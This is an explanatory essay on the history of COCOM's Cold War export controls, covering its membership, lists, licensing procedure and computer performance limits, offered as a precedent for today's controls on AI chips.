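# COCOM's Cold War technology controls as a precedent for restricting AI chips

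## What was COCOM, and how did it work?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) was an informal committee in which the United States and its allies agreed, between 1949 and 1994, on which goods and know-how their firms could not freely sell to the Soviet Union and other communist states. Those goods included computers, which is why COCOM often comes up in debates about current US restrictions on selling AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at once, and these make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model.

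People draw opposite lessons from COCOM's history. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry call it the longest case study of high-tech export controls and think it broadly worked, though they expect today's controls to work less well. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 scholarly article, uses COCOM to argue that controls on China will grow, leak and set allies against each other.

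An export control forbids firms to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular sale, usually to a particular buyer for a stated use. Few people object to requiring licences for missiles. Controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are more contentious. These items include jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. A computer that runs a tractor factory's payroll may also be able to calculate a missile's flight, and a buyer who wants it for both can list only the payroll on the order form.

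Countries needed a committee to coordinate their export controls because a control imposed by one country alone may achieve little. If a Soviet ministry could buy a machine in Frankfurt that American rules kept it from buying in Boston, the Boston firm would lose the sale and the ministry would still get the machine.

### An agreement without a treaty

COCOM grew out of private talks between the United States, Britain and France, and by 1948 American officials were trying to bring in other western European governments. The Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb made the talks more urgent. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) dates the agreed framework to November 1949 and the start of operations to 1 January 1950, so either year can be treated as the founding date. The Office, which advised the US Congress, could find out little more because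 the founders had worked in secret, and it doubted that they had ever put their understanding in writing.

COCOM was not based on a treaty, and its members had no legal duty to attend meetings or carry out decisions. This suited several members, because a public commitment might have conflicted with their own laws or provoked opposition at home. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal COCOM would probably collapse, since some members, especially France, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

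Governments went along with COCOM in its early years, even though it could not bind them, in large part because of American aid. In 1949 the United States gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while those countries' trade with eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. That trade overtook American aid in 1955. By 1979 the Office judged that the United States had lost this leverage, but it found that officials in Europe and Japan still thought COCOM useful.

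COCOM began with seven countries: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, and Spain in the 1980s. *Export Controls*, a 1990 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), listed 17 members, including Australia. They were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside as neutrals, although both made some of the goods on COCOM's lists. They cooperated informally and, in GAO's view, somewhat unpredictably.

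The founders had planned a senior body, the Consultative Group, in which ministers or their representatives would settle questions of principle. It soon stopped meeting, and the work fell to COCOM itself, a permanent committee of mid-level diplomats and technical specialists in Paris. During the Korean War the members added a China Committee, ChinCom, which applied stricter limits to China and North Korea than COCOM applied to the Soviet Union. The members ended this difference in 1957.

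### The lists and the rule of unanimity

COCOM kept three lists. The munitions list covered military items, and the atomic energy list covered nuclear materials, reactors and their components. These two caused little argument, and the committee spent most of its time on the industrial list, which covered dual-use items, including computers. In the 1970s the industrial list had three grades of control. Members embargoed some items, allowed exports of others up to a fixed quantity, and let a third group be exported freely as long as the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to COCOM.

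COCOM kept its lists secret, but several members published national lists that were almost identical. The American list marked which items the allies controlled jointly and which the United States controlled alone, so a reader could work out COCOM's industrial list by removing the items that only the United States controlled.

COCOM relied on member governments to propose items for control, and the members argued over the proposals in periodic reviews. As guidance, they agreed in 1978 on criteria for a "strategic" item, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) sets out. An item qualified if it was designed for military use, if it embodied unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or if the communist states had a shortage of it that they could not overcome within a reasonable time in a war.

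The embargo list had 86 entries in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and later settled at around 150. The political scientists Cupitt and McIntyre compiled these figures from published national lists and private interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reprints them. The figures are a crude measure of how much the embargo covered, since one entry may cover a single alloy and another a large part of an industry.

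Every decision needed unanimity: what to put on the lists, which countries to treat as forbidden destinations, and whether to allow a particular sale. In practice, a decision passed if no member blocked it, even if some disliked it.

The negotiations over the 1959 list show how the rule worked. The members disagreed about a few items of electronic equipment and postponed the new list by a month, to 1 February 1960, in the hope of a compromise. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the United States was ready to relax controls on two items that mattered to Britain. The French delegation would accept this only if the Americans also reached a settlement on three others. The Americans refused, and the month ended without agreement.

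Unanimity also made it hard to take anything off a list, because one member's objection could keep an item under control even when every other member no longer supported the restriction. In 1987, an expert panel called this a mistake in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel accepted that new controls should require every member's agreement. But it argued that a government made to keep an old control against its judgment might support it in name only and enforce it loosely, which would damage the credibility of the whole embargo.

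The United States never restricted its own list to the items on the joint list. A 1950 State Department paper advised acting alone if the partners would not agree to the American proposals, and the American national list remained the longest and strictest throughout COCOM's existence.

### One computer sale, step by step

Suppose that in 1977 a Dutch manufacturer wants to sell a computer to a steelworks in the Soviet Union. The firm applies to the Dutch government for an export licence, since it cannot approach COCOM itself. Its application describes the machine, the buyer and the intended use.

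Dutch officials compare the machine's technical specifications with the industrial list. (A later section explains how the members set performance limits for computers.) The Dutch can license a machine below the limits on their own authority. As the system developed, the members also defined a middle band of goods that they expected to approve for suitable buyers. This machine is too powerful for the middle band, and the embargo covers it.

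The Dutch government can now refuse the licence, which ends the matter. If it supports the sale, it asks COCOM for an exception, which is permission to sell an item on the control list. The request goes to the other members, whose representatives meet every week in Paris to consider such cases. They have 18 days to decide, with an automatic two-week extension if they have not finished and further weekly extensions if the Dutch want to continue the request.

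Each member government reviewed the file. In Washington, the State Department passed it to a working group of officials from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If they disagreed, the case went to more senior officials in the same departments. GAO noted in 1979 that the State Department based its recommendation to COCOM on this interdepartmental committee's unanimous agreement. Because COCOM also required unanimity, one department in Washington could hold up a sale that the other fourteen governments were willing to allow.

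The United States often waited. GAO looked at 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than the other members, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Some of the American officials who handled the requests did not know there were deadlines.

Suppose the Americans do object because they fear the steelworks will share its computer with a weapons laboratory. The Dutch can withdraw the request or bargain, for example by offering a less powerful model or conditions on who may use the machine and for what. If no objections remain, COCOM informs the Dutch government that it approves, and the Dutch government issues the licence. If the machine is of American origin, the seller also needs a separate re-export licence from the US Commerce Department, because US export law still applies to American goods once they are abroad.

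Most requests succeeded. Of the 1,087 that COCOM considered in 1977, members approved 836 and refused 31, governments withdrew 44, and 176 were still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that were refused. Computers made up well over half of the approved requests by value. Nearly half of the exceptions granted in 1978 went to American firms, which led the world in computers.

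Measured by value, COCOM appears to have stopped more trade than these numbers suggest. In 1976 the members approved sales worth $162 million and refused sales worth only $24 million, but governments withdrew requests worth $187 million. A few very large deals may explain that figure, and nobody recorded why each government withdrew, but a government that expected an objection had good reason to withdraw first. The most awkward cases never reached the committee because governments settled them at a high political level, as when Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. The numbers also leave out sales that firms never attempted because they expected a refusal.

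After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for Soviet purchases of items under the general embargo. Under that policy, the imaginary steelworks could not have bought its computer. The members loosened the rules for China, however, accepting an American proposal in 1985 to let more capable goods go there without collective review.

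### Who enforced the decisions

COCOM's role ended once a licence was issued or refused. It had no inspectors to check how buyers used exported goods, and it could not try or fine firms that shipped them under false papers. Only the exporter's own government could prosecute, under its own law, and members differed widely in how hard they tried. A National Academies panel found in 1987 that few members checked on buyers in other Western countries, either before a sale or after delivery, although goods could pass through those countries on their way to the Soviet bloc.

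A government that defied a decision faced no formal penalty either. The procedure even allowed a member to declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale that the others had rejected. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had used this right only about 12 times in 30 years. That suggests more discipline than one would expect without penalties, although the count leaves out any sales that governments allowed quietly. If one member suspected another of cheating, it complained privately through diplomatic channels.

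### From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM's lists shrank quickly once communist rule in eastern Europe began to collapse. In June 1990 the members cut the industrial list by a third and agreed to replace the remainder with a shorter "core list", whose contents they settled in May 1991. Fitzwater (1991), speaking as White House press secretary, put the further reduction at 50 per cent, which would leave about a third of the controls that had been in place before June 1990. The change removed controls on most of the computers that American firms were then exporting. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary received easier terms because they had promised to stop Western technology from passing on to the Soviet Union.

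COCOM closed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, the 17 members decided on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Each country agreed to keep using the old lists under its own law while a successor was negotiated. Negotiators agreed on the successor at Wassenaar, in the Netherlands, on 19 December 1995 according to the official history, or a day earlier according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997). The 33 founding members adopted the founding document in July 1996, and the new lists took effect that November.

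The Wassenaar Arrangement still keeps a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, but unlike COCOM, it names no target country. Members exchange information about their exports, but each decides whether to approve its own sales, and none can block another's. COCOM existed to restrain the Soviet Union, whereas Russia, the Soviet Union's main successor, was a founding member of Wassenaar. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has more recently obstructed updates to the control lists. China is neither a member nor an agreed target, and the United States has built its controls on China outside the arrangement, through its own rules and separate understandings with small groups of allies.

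## What was COCOM meant to achieve?

COCOM's members agreed that they should hold back the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about how broadly. Some officials favored economic warfare, which aimed to weaken the whole Soviet economy. They reasoned that a shortage of copper or cotton would help the West even if none of it would have gone into weapons, because a poorer Soviet Union could afford only a smaller army. Others wanted only a strategic embargo, which would withhold goods with direct military value and let ordinary trade continue. The US government tended to favor economic warfare in times of crisis, while most of its partners would agree only to the strategic embargo, and with some reluctance.

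American officials used the phrase "war potential", which covered both aims. In March 1948 the commerce secretary, Averell Harriman, announced that a committee was working out policy on exports that would add to the "war potential" of the Soviet Union and its satellites, according to a note to the Department of Commerce's *Export Controls to Eastern Europe*. The phrase covers wheat fields that feed soldiers as well as tank factories.

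### What economic warfare would have hit

The State Department's *Vulnerability of the Soviet Bloc to Existing and Tightened Western Economic Controls* (1951) illustrates the broader aim. Its analysts judged export controls by whether they would reduce the Soviet bloc's current production or slow the growth of its capacity to produce. They thought that withholding copper, tin, ball bearings or spare parts would hurt current production, and that an embargo on textile fibres would cut Soviet textile output by 10 to 15 per cent. They looked to controls on oil-drilling equipment, power generators and complex machine tools to slow growth. One of the few entries that mention weapons is the one on electronic equipment, where they expected an embargo to affect military potential directly.

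The same analysts doubted that economic warfare could achieve much. The bloc earned little more than 1 per cent of its income from trade with the outside world, compared with 3 per cent for the United States and 18 per cent for Britain. Within a few years the bloc's planners could move workers and capital to relieve the worst shortages, and they could spread the losses across a state-run economy in which no private firm would go bankrupt.

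The Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, was blunter in its companion to the State Department's study, concluding that economic warfare "cannot be a decisive weapon". It saw a good case for denying the bloc all machinery and essential raw materials only if war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and would start within a year. Otherwise it preferred to withhold selected goods, especially those that took a lot of skilled labour to make, because skilled labour was the bloc's greatest shortage. It thought a near-total embargo would provoke retaliation, might cost friendly countries $500 million a year, and would be hard to turn back from short of war.

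The right aim therefore depended partly on how long the rivalry would last. A government that expects war within months wants its enemy to run short of copper now, while one that expects decades of hostility needs controls that its allies will still be willing to enforce ten years later.

### From the Korean War to the cut of 1954

In April 1951, with Chinese troops fighting Americans in Korea, President Truman approved the National Security Council's *NSC 104/2*, a new policy on trade with the communist states, according to the State Department. *NSC 104/2* kept a complete ban on American exports to China and North Korea. It also banned exports of arms, atomic energy items and anything in short supply to the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. Officials were to judge other goods by their "strategic value to the Soviet bloc" and generally approve those that had none.

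On paper, American policy towards the Soviet Union was selective even during the Korean War. But goods in short supply are not necessarily connected with weapons, and the council was also considering methods of wartime blockade. It planned to study buying up strategic materials in third countries to keep them from the Soviet bloc, and denying ports, fuel and insurance to ships that carried embargoed cargo. Officials were also to work out when freezing Soviet dollars would make sense. COCOM's own embargo list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952.

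President Eisenhower's officials reopened the question in 1953 and gave the council four options: keep, abandon, intensify or narrow the controls. Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for Far Eastern affairs, argued in *Review of Economic Defense Policy* for a study of intensifying them, at least for China. He regarded trade controls as almost the only non-military pressure that the Chinese leaders seemed to fear.

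Eisenhower thought policy should depend on which side gained more from the trade, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 4 June. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, had a more practical reason to loosen the controls on eastern Europe. The United States had got its allies to comply by threatening to cut off their aid, and it was now cutting the aid anyway. The council decided to move towards the narrower option for the Soviet bloc and to leave policy on China unchanged.

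The resulting policy, whose objectives the State Department reprints, was to "control selectively" the exports that contributed significantly to Soviet war potential and to seek the "maximum net security advantage" from the remaining trade. This departed from economic warfare, which treats any gain to the enemy as a loss. Under the new policy, a sale that helped the Soviet Union could still be worth making if it helped the West more.

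On 1 March 1954 Churchill's government proposed to shorten the lists by about half, while the American review was heading for a cut of about 10 to 15 per cent, according to the CIA's *Summary of the NSC Discussion on the East-West Trade Problem*. At the meeting that the CIA summarised, General Smith of the State Department said his colleagues were now convinced that the West could put effective economic pressure on the Soviet bloc. Eisenhower was less sure about the long run, and asked how the United States would deal with its allies' surpluses if they could not sell them to the East. Some of the argument was about American supplies rather than Soviet power. When the commerce secretary objected to lifting controls on nickel, he pointed out that the United States was having great difficulty getting enough of it for its own stockpile.

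On 19 March, in *President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Churchill*, Eisenhower accepted shorter, simpler controls but refused to cut them as far as the British wanted. He insisted on keeping controls on goods of "high war-potential significance" that the Soviet bloc seriously lacked and could not soon make for itself, even if they had wide civilian uses. Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid programme, then negotiated a bargain in London to take the less strategic items off the lists in return for tighter British and French controls on the rest. The National Security Council (1954) accepted it on 1 April, and the members brought in the shorter lists that August.

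The 1954 cut shortened COCOM's lists and changed its aim. The United States could no longer expect its partners to help hold back Soviet industry as a whole. But the change was partly a concession to Britain, and the new test did not limit the embargo to weapons. The test depended on what the Soviet economy lacked, which could include metals whose shortage would affect factories before armies.

British ministers kept pressing for looser controls. In early 1958 Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, told Dulles that trying to stop the Soviet Union from becoming an industrial power was out of date, because it already was one.

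### Détente and the return of wider aims

In the 1960s the members settled on a fairly narrow embargo, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that COCOM worked reasonably well in this period. The allies kept asking for more trade. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on computer controls, argues that pressure from western Europe led the United States to permit some computer trade with communist eastern Europe. By 1967 this trade included licences for production lines that made low-performance machines.

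During détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s, American officials also began to see technology as something they could offer the Soviets. Some in the State Department wanted to relax controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, a decision that was later regretted. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the machines probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. In 1951 the State Department had listed equipment for making bearings among the goods whose denial would slow Soviet industrial growth, and an official who considered only growth could easily have overlooked the equipment's use in missile production.

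The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led American officials to return to their broader Korean War aim of undermining the Soviet "war economy". They pressed the other members to control more goods with ordinary commercial uses, including personal computers.

Anger over Afghanistan was only part of the reason. A strategic embargo depends on separating the military part of an economy from the civilian part, and this had become harder as weapons came to rely on electronics. After the Bucy Report of 1976, the Pentagon had also started to worry more about manufacturing know-how than about finished products. A government can at least ask who will use a particular computer, but a buyer who learns how to make chips can use them in washing machines, missiles, and products that nobody has yet designed.

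An official who cares only about weapons can therefore end up wanting many of the same controls as an advocate of economic warfare. Because missiles depend on chips and chips depend on factories, he asks for controls on the factories too. In practice, the embargo can come to serve the purpose of weakening the Soviet economy even if nobody decided that it should.

### Controls as punishment and reward

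The United States also used export controls to influence what Soviet leaders did, and had tried something similar with China in 1953. According to the State Department, Eisenhower believed trade controls were one of the main reasons the Chinese had sought an armistice in Korea, and he wanted the allies to keep the controls until the political talks were over.

President Carter restricted exports in response to the 1978 trial of Anatoly Shcharansky, a Jewish dissident whom a Soviet court convicted of treason. Officials on Carter's National Security Council staff favoured "conditioned flexibility". To influence Soviet behaviour, the United States would control goods that COCOM allowed its members to sell, such as oil and gas exploration equipment and common computer products. The Export Administration Act of 1979 set out the president's power to restrict exports for foreign policy reasons.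 Carter used that power after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan used it after Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981 to suppress the Solidarity trade union.

The Kama River trucks became the best-known example of how these motives mixed. Western equipment had gone into the huge Soviet factory that made them, when officials regarded such equipment as non-strategic. The Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan later used trucks from the factory.

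Members of Congress who disliked détente exploited this. Their complaint could mean that trucks had more military value than officials had thought, which is an argument about where to draw the line in a strategic embargo. It could also mean that a country that invades its neighbour should not have American machinery, whatever it makes with it. Politicians did not need to choose between these meanings, but officials in Paris did, because only the first concerned COCOM's agreed purpose.

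The allies objected to this on principle as well as for commercial reasons. They refused to let COCOM be "transformed into a political instrument", a phrase that *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes from an earlier study, and they resented what they saw as American attempts to present foreign policy goals as national security. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic complained of "light switch" diplomacy, because they could not plan around a contract if Washington might block the trade after the next crisis and allow it again after the next summit.

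The two uses of controls also undermine each other. If the United States blocks a computer because it could help design warheads, and the Soviet Union then releases a dissident, the release is no reason to sell the computer, which is still just as useful for warheads. A punishment, by contrast, gives the other side a reason to behave better only if it ends when the behaviour improves. Each time Washington eased a restriction as a reward, its partners wondered whether the item had ever been dangerous. The most serious quarrel of this kind came in 1982, over a gas pipeline from Siberia.

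### The same computer for a different buyer

American policy towards China reversed during COCOM's lifetime. In 1953, according to the State Department, Eisenhower's National Security Council justified treating China more harshly than the Soviet Union on the ground that China was a "military aggressor". For several years COCOM's special limits on China were also stricter than its limits on the Soviet Union. By 1983 China was still a communist state, but it had broken with Moscow, and American officials saw it as a counterweight to Soviet power. That year the Reagan administration moved it into the same licensing group as most friendly countries. COCOM eased its own controls on China two years later.

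According to the CIA, the director of central intelligence warned at the 1954 council meeting on the British proposal that goods freed for sale to the Soviet Union would travel on to China by the Trans-Siberian Railway. By 1985 the two countries' positions had reversed, and a Chinese buyer could get equipment that the members still withheld from a Soviet one.

COCOM's members judged a technology by the threat they thought its buyer posed. They treated China and the Soviet Union differently, even though a computer performs the same in either country. This fits a strategic embargo much better than a campaign to weaken communist economies in general. It also made the embargo more political than its technical lists suggested, because deciding who was a threat was a matter of foreign policy.

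### A lead to keep or a race to win?

Export controls can also serve two purposes that people easily confuse. One is military denial, which means keeping an adversary's forces weaker than they would otherwise be, with no assumed end point. The other is winning a decisive race, in which reaching some capability first is thought to give a lasting or irreversible advantage. Anyone who claims that COCOM existed for military denial should be able to show that its founders did not have such a race in mind.

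The early policy papers support that claim. Neither the National Security Council's 1951 policy nor the objectives it adopted in 1953 named a capability that the West had to reach first, or a date after which the controls would have achieved their purpose. The nearest thing to a deadline in these papers is the Economic Cooperation Administration's hypothetical war within a year. The agency was asking how to prepare for a war, and did not suggest that either side could win the rivalry by inventing something first.

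The absence is more telling because both superpowers were trying to build a hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the United States tested its first device the following year. Yet the council dealt with atomic energy items in the same sentence as ordinary arms and scarce goods. If officials had thought of export controls as a way to win the race for the hydrogen bomb, they would probably have mentioned it.

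Papers from the early 1950s do not show what officials thought in the 1980s, when microelectronics had become central to weapons. But later evidence supports the same conclusion, because officials described success in terms of lead time, the number of years by which one side fields a technology before the other. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, said in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics. The department later measured the damage from Soviet technology theft by how many years the theft had taken off that lead. Cappiello likewise finds that Western policymakers came to value computer controls as a way to widen the technology gap.

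A delay has a different value when the goal is to keep a lead than when it is to win a race. Suppose NATO fields a new radar computer in 1980 and the Soviet Union would have its own version by 1983. If export controls delay the Soviet version until 1985, NATO has the advantage for five years instead of three. By then NATO should have a better computer, which the Soviet Union would again need time to match. The controls add some security for the West each year, as long as members enforce them and Western firms keep innovating. If a smuggler gets one machine through, the lead in that technology may shrink, but NATO can still hope to be ahead in the next.

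Suppose instead that the first side to build a certain system gains a permanent advantage, and that the West will build it in 1985. Delaying the Soviet Union by two years could decide which side gains that advantage if the Soviet Union would otherwise have finished in 1984, but would be worth almost nothing if it would otherwise have finished in 1990. Once either side has built the system, the controls can no longer change the outcome.

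COCOM's members could also imagine the Soviet system changing so much that it stopped being a threat. They would then no longer need a technological lead, but officials in 1950 or 1980 had no date for such a change to plan around. Each year they had to persuade governments and firms to give up sales for a benefit that would need defending again the next year.

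## How did COCOM decide which computers were too powerful to sell?

A customs officer can't tell what a general-purpose computer will be used for by inspecting it, as he could with a torpedo, because the computer has no military marking and runs whatever program its owner loads. In the mid-1970s the Ford administration let the American firm Control Data sell several of its Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, though nothing about the machines confined them to that use.

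COCOM's members and the US government set a performance limit for computers. A firm could sell a machine below the limit fairly easily, while a faster one needed a licence, an exception or special safeguards. Officials could work out a computer's rating from its technical specifications, without guessing what the buyer would do with it. But the limit stayed the same until they agreed to change it, while computers kept getting faster.

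### Rating a machine

COCOM's computer lists at first used a measure of speed called the processing data rate. For supercomputers, the United States relied on a separate 1984 agreement to coordinate sales with Japan, the only other country that made them in the early 1980s. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), this agreement supplemented COCOM by covering sales to non-communist countries.

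According to *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, the two governments listed the ten or so fastest computers by name for seven years. They added a new machine if it could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations a second, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, which is common in physics and engineering. The Commerce Department did not publish the rules, and manufacturers came to think its decisions were arbitrary.

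In December 1988 the department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, as Congress had demanded. The proposed threshold was 160 million floating-point operations a second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a machine from the 1970s.

In June 1990, COCOM adopted a new measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It counted other operations as well as floating-point ones, and it adjusted for word length, the number of binary digits a processor handles at once. Officials could use it to rate slow and fast computers on one scale. The United States and Japan switched to it in 1991, when they stopped naming specific machines and set their supercomputer limit at 195 MTOPS.

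The buyer of a computer above that limit might have to accept 24-hour surveillance of the machine, audits of what it had run, or restrictions on who could enter the room. The number of conditions depended on the buyer's country. Close allies such as Britain faced few, while the two governments would generally refuse a sale to Iran whatever it promised.

MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measure how fast a computer could work if nothing slowed it down. A machine whose processors spend half their time waiting for data therefore gets the same rating as one that keeps the same processors busy. Goodman and colleagues also pointed out that some military systems depend mainly on communication between computers, which the rating did not measure.

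### Controlling the know-how

Performance limits apply to finished computers, but the Bucy Report of 1976 had drawn the Pentagon's attention to the know-how needed to make them. A country that learns to make computers can replace and improve them, whereas any it imports will soon be out of date.

This argument expanded the control lists, partly because know-how is harder to assess than a computer. An official can approve a computer if its speed is below a set limit, but has to judge whether a set of drawings or a training course might help the buyer make something dangerous, and many of them might. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, counts the new emphasis on "critical technologies" among the trends that weakened support for a tight embargo.

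The Export Administration Act required the Defense Department to keep a Militarily Critical Technologies List, a catalogue of technologies the department considers critical to American military superiority. Officials are supposed to consult it when they judge a proposed sale. In the 1990s the department used the list to classify high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare.

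William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thought this proved very little. He told a 1998 hearing that computers can be useful to weapons designers without being necessary, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in the American arsenal had been designed on computers rated below 1,000 MTOPS.

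### The personal computer and the workstation

Apple released the first commercially viable personal computer in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981. Manufacturers around the world were soon making them by the million. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American officials pressed their partners to control personal computers, even though a traveller could buy one in a shop.

In January 1985, the Commerce Department relented and let firms freely export the first generation of mass-market computers, including the IBM PC-XT. Goodman and colleagues explain that these machines were small, numerous and sold through too many channels for any government to track, so their military value no longer determined whether they could be exported. The department had not concluded that they were useless to the Soviet armed forces. From then on, officials treated mass-market computers and high-end systems as different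 problems.

The argument inside Washington continued. American manufacturers wanted a clear definition of a supercomputer, partly to stop the Defense Department from interfering when allies re-exported American desktops and mainframes with supercomputer-like performance to the Soviet bloc. Johnston reports that the department still delayed or weakened several attempts to loosen the rules.

Western firms' own mass production made COCOM's limits hard to defend, and competition from outside the alliance added to the pressure. In May 1991 COCOM's members agreed to lift controls on goods that were widely available from non-members, and they concluded that the best computers available from those sources reached only 26 MTOPS. Western firms still had little outside competition above that level.

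The same thing soon happened with workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios used. By 1993 some of them exceeded 195 MTOPS, so their makers had to follow rules written for supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that year, an employee asked him to raise the limit because her company was already building machines above it.

In September 1993, the Clinton administration proposed raising the supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan had to agree, and it would accept no more than 1,500. Negotiators settled on 1,500 in December, and the Commerce Department wrote it into the regulations in February 1994. Johnston writes that the administration raised the limit to 2,000 in 1993, but that was only the proposal. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla 1996) gives 1,500 for the same year. Some accounts of 1993 also give 500 MTOPS, but that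 figure concerns COCOM's own controls.

### The three premises

In 1995, a year after COCOM closed, the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study to help them set the next limit. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months to complete it. They wanted a method that other people could repeat with new data, because earlier reviews had mostly been contests between industry and government departments.

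They argued that a performance limit makes sense only if three premises hold:

- Some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved without high-performance computers, or can be solved only very badly.
- Some countries of concern have the scientists and the military organisation to work on these problems.
- The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

Withholding a computer is useful only if weapons designers need it, the buyer's country could use it, and the machine can be controlled. Goodman and colleagues thought that all three conditions held during the Cold War. The computers did work such as designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, the main adversaries were few and technically advanced, and supercomputers were hard to hide. Johnston adds that early supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on long-term help from the manufacturer.

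The premises can be used to set numerical limits on performance. The lower limit is the performance below which control is hopeless. Goodman and colleagues estimated it from what countries of concern could already build and how hard Western machines were to control. A computer is harder to control if it is small, if its maker has sold thousands, if dealers resell it, or if the owner can upgrade it without help. They also assumed that a new model takes up to two years to spread through the market.

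The upper bound was the computing power needed for the least demanding important military application that still required a computer above the lower bound. If the government sets its limit higher than this, it stops controlling machines that an adversary would need for that work.

In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of weapons research and design applications began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have met all three premises. A limit of 3,000 would have burdened sales of machines that a determined buyer could get anyway, and a limit of 8,000 would have released computers powerful enough for the weapons research and design work. They left the choice within the workable range to the government, depending on how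 cautious it wanted to be about the military applications.

But the range was about to close. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, machines good enough for the weapons design group would be uncontrollable within about two years, and those for the operations group by 2000. Officials could then look for more demanding applications to protect, such as the design of advanced armour, some of which needed up to 21,000 MTOPS according to Arquilla. But this would work only if they found important applications above the lower bound as fast as the bound rose. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most national security applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines, or would be by 2000.

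Arquilla objected that the study had worked out the limits without discussing the risks of selling supercomputers to political and military rivals. He also asked why the United States should make things easier for a rival it could not stop. He noted that British controls on steam engines in the mid-nineteenth century raised French naval costs by more than 35 per cent, but acknowledged the drawback that France responded by developing its own industry. Goodman and colleagues accepted that imposing delay and expense on an adversary has value, but thought that the extra cost of evading the controls dropped quickly for computers below the study's lower bound.

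### The limits of 1996 and GAO's criticism

The Clinton administration announced new limits in October 1995, before the study was published, and they took effect in January 1996. The administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost none. South Korea, most of Latin America and several central European countries needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS.

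Russia and China were in the third tier, where the limit depended on the buyer. Military buyers needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000.

The 7,000 figure matches the Stanford study's upper bound. The 2,000 figure is harder to explain, because the study had concluded that exports of computers well above that level could already not be controlled. When GAO asked how they had chosen it, officials said only that they had wanted to be conservative, and they could not produce an analysis or minutes of their meetings.

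Setting different limits for civilian and military buyers also meant that someone again had to find out who the buyer was, which a performance limit had been meant to avoid. At first the administration left this to the exporter. In China, the line between civilian and military bodies was often unclear, and the exporter might lack information that only the US government had. By 1998 investigators were looking into the illegal shipment of 17 American computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine.

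In September 1998, GAO made two main criticisms of the 1995 study. First, GAO found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were available worldwide and impossible to control. The study had not calculated what control would cost, and its thresholds were vague. One threshold, for example, was that a model might become hard to track once its maker had sold anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. Second, GAO complained that the study covered American military uses of computers but not what China, Russia or India could do with them, although the government had asked for that assessment.

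Goodman answered the second complaint by saying that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data, and that the study had recommended that it should. On the first complaint, GAO's witnesses told the Senate that the researchers considered their evidence sufficient. The researchers had admitted that they were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable", and that they had not fully met its terms when they applied it to machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Reinsch defended the researchers more firmly in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing. He said they had confidential company data they could not print, and that the market had since developed as they predicted.

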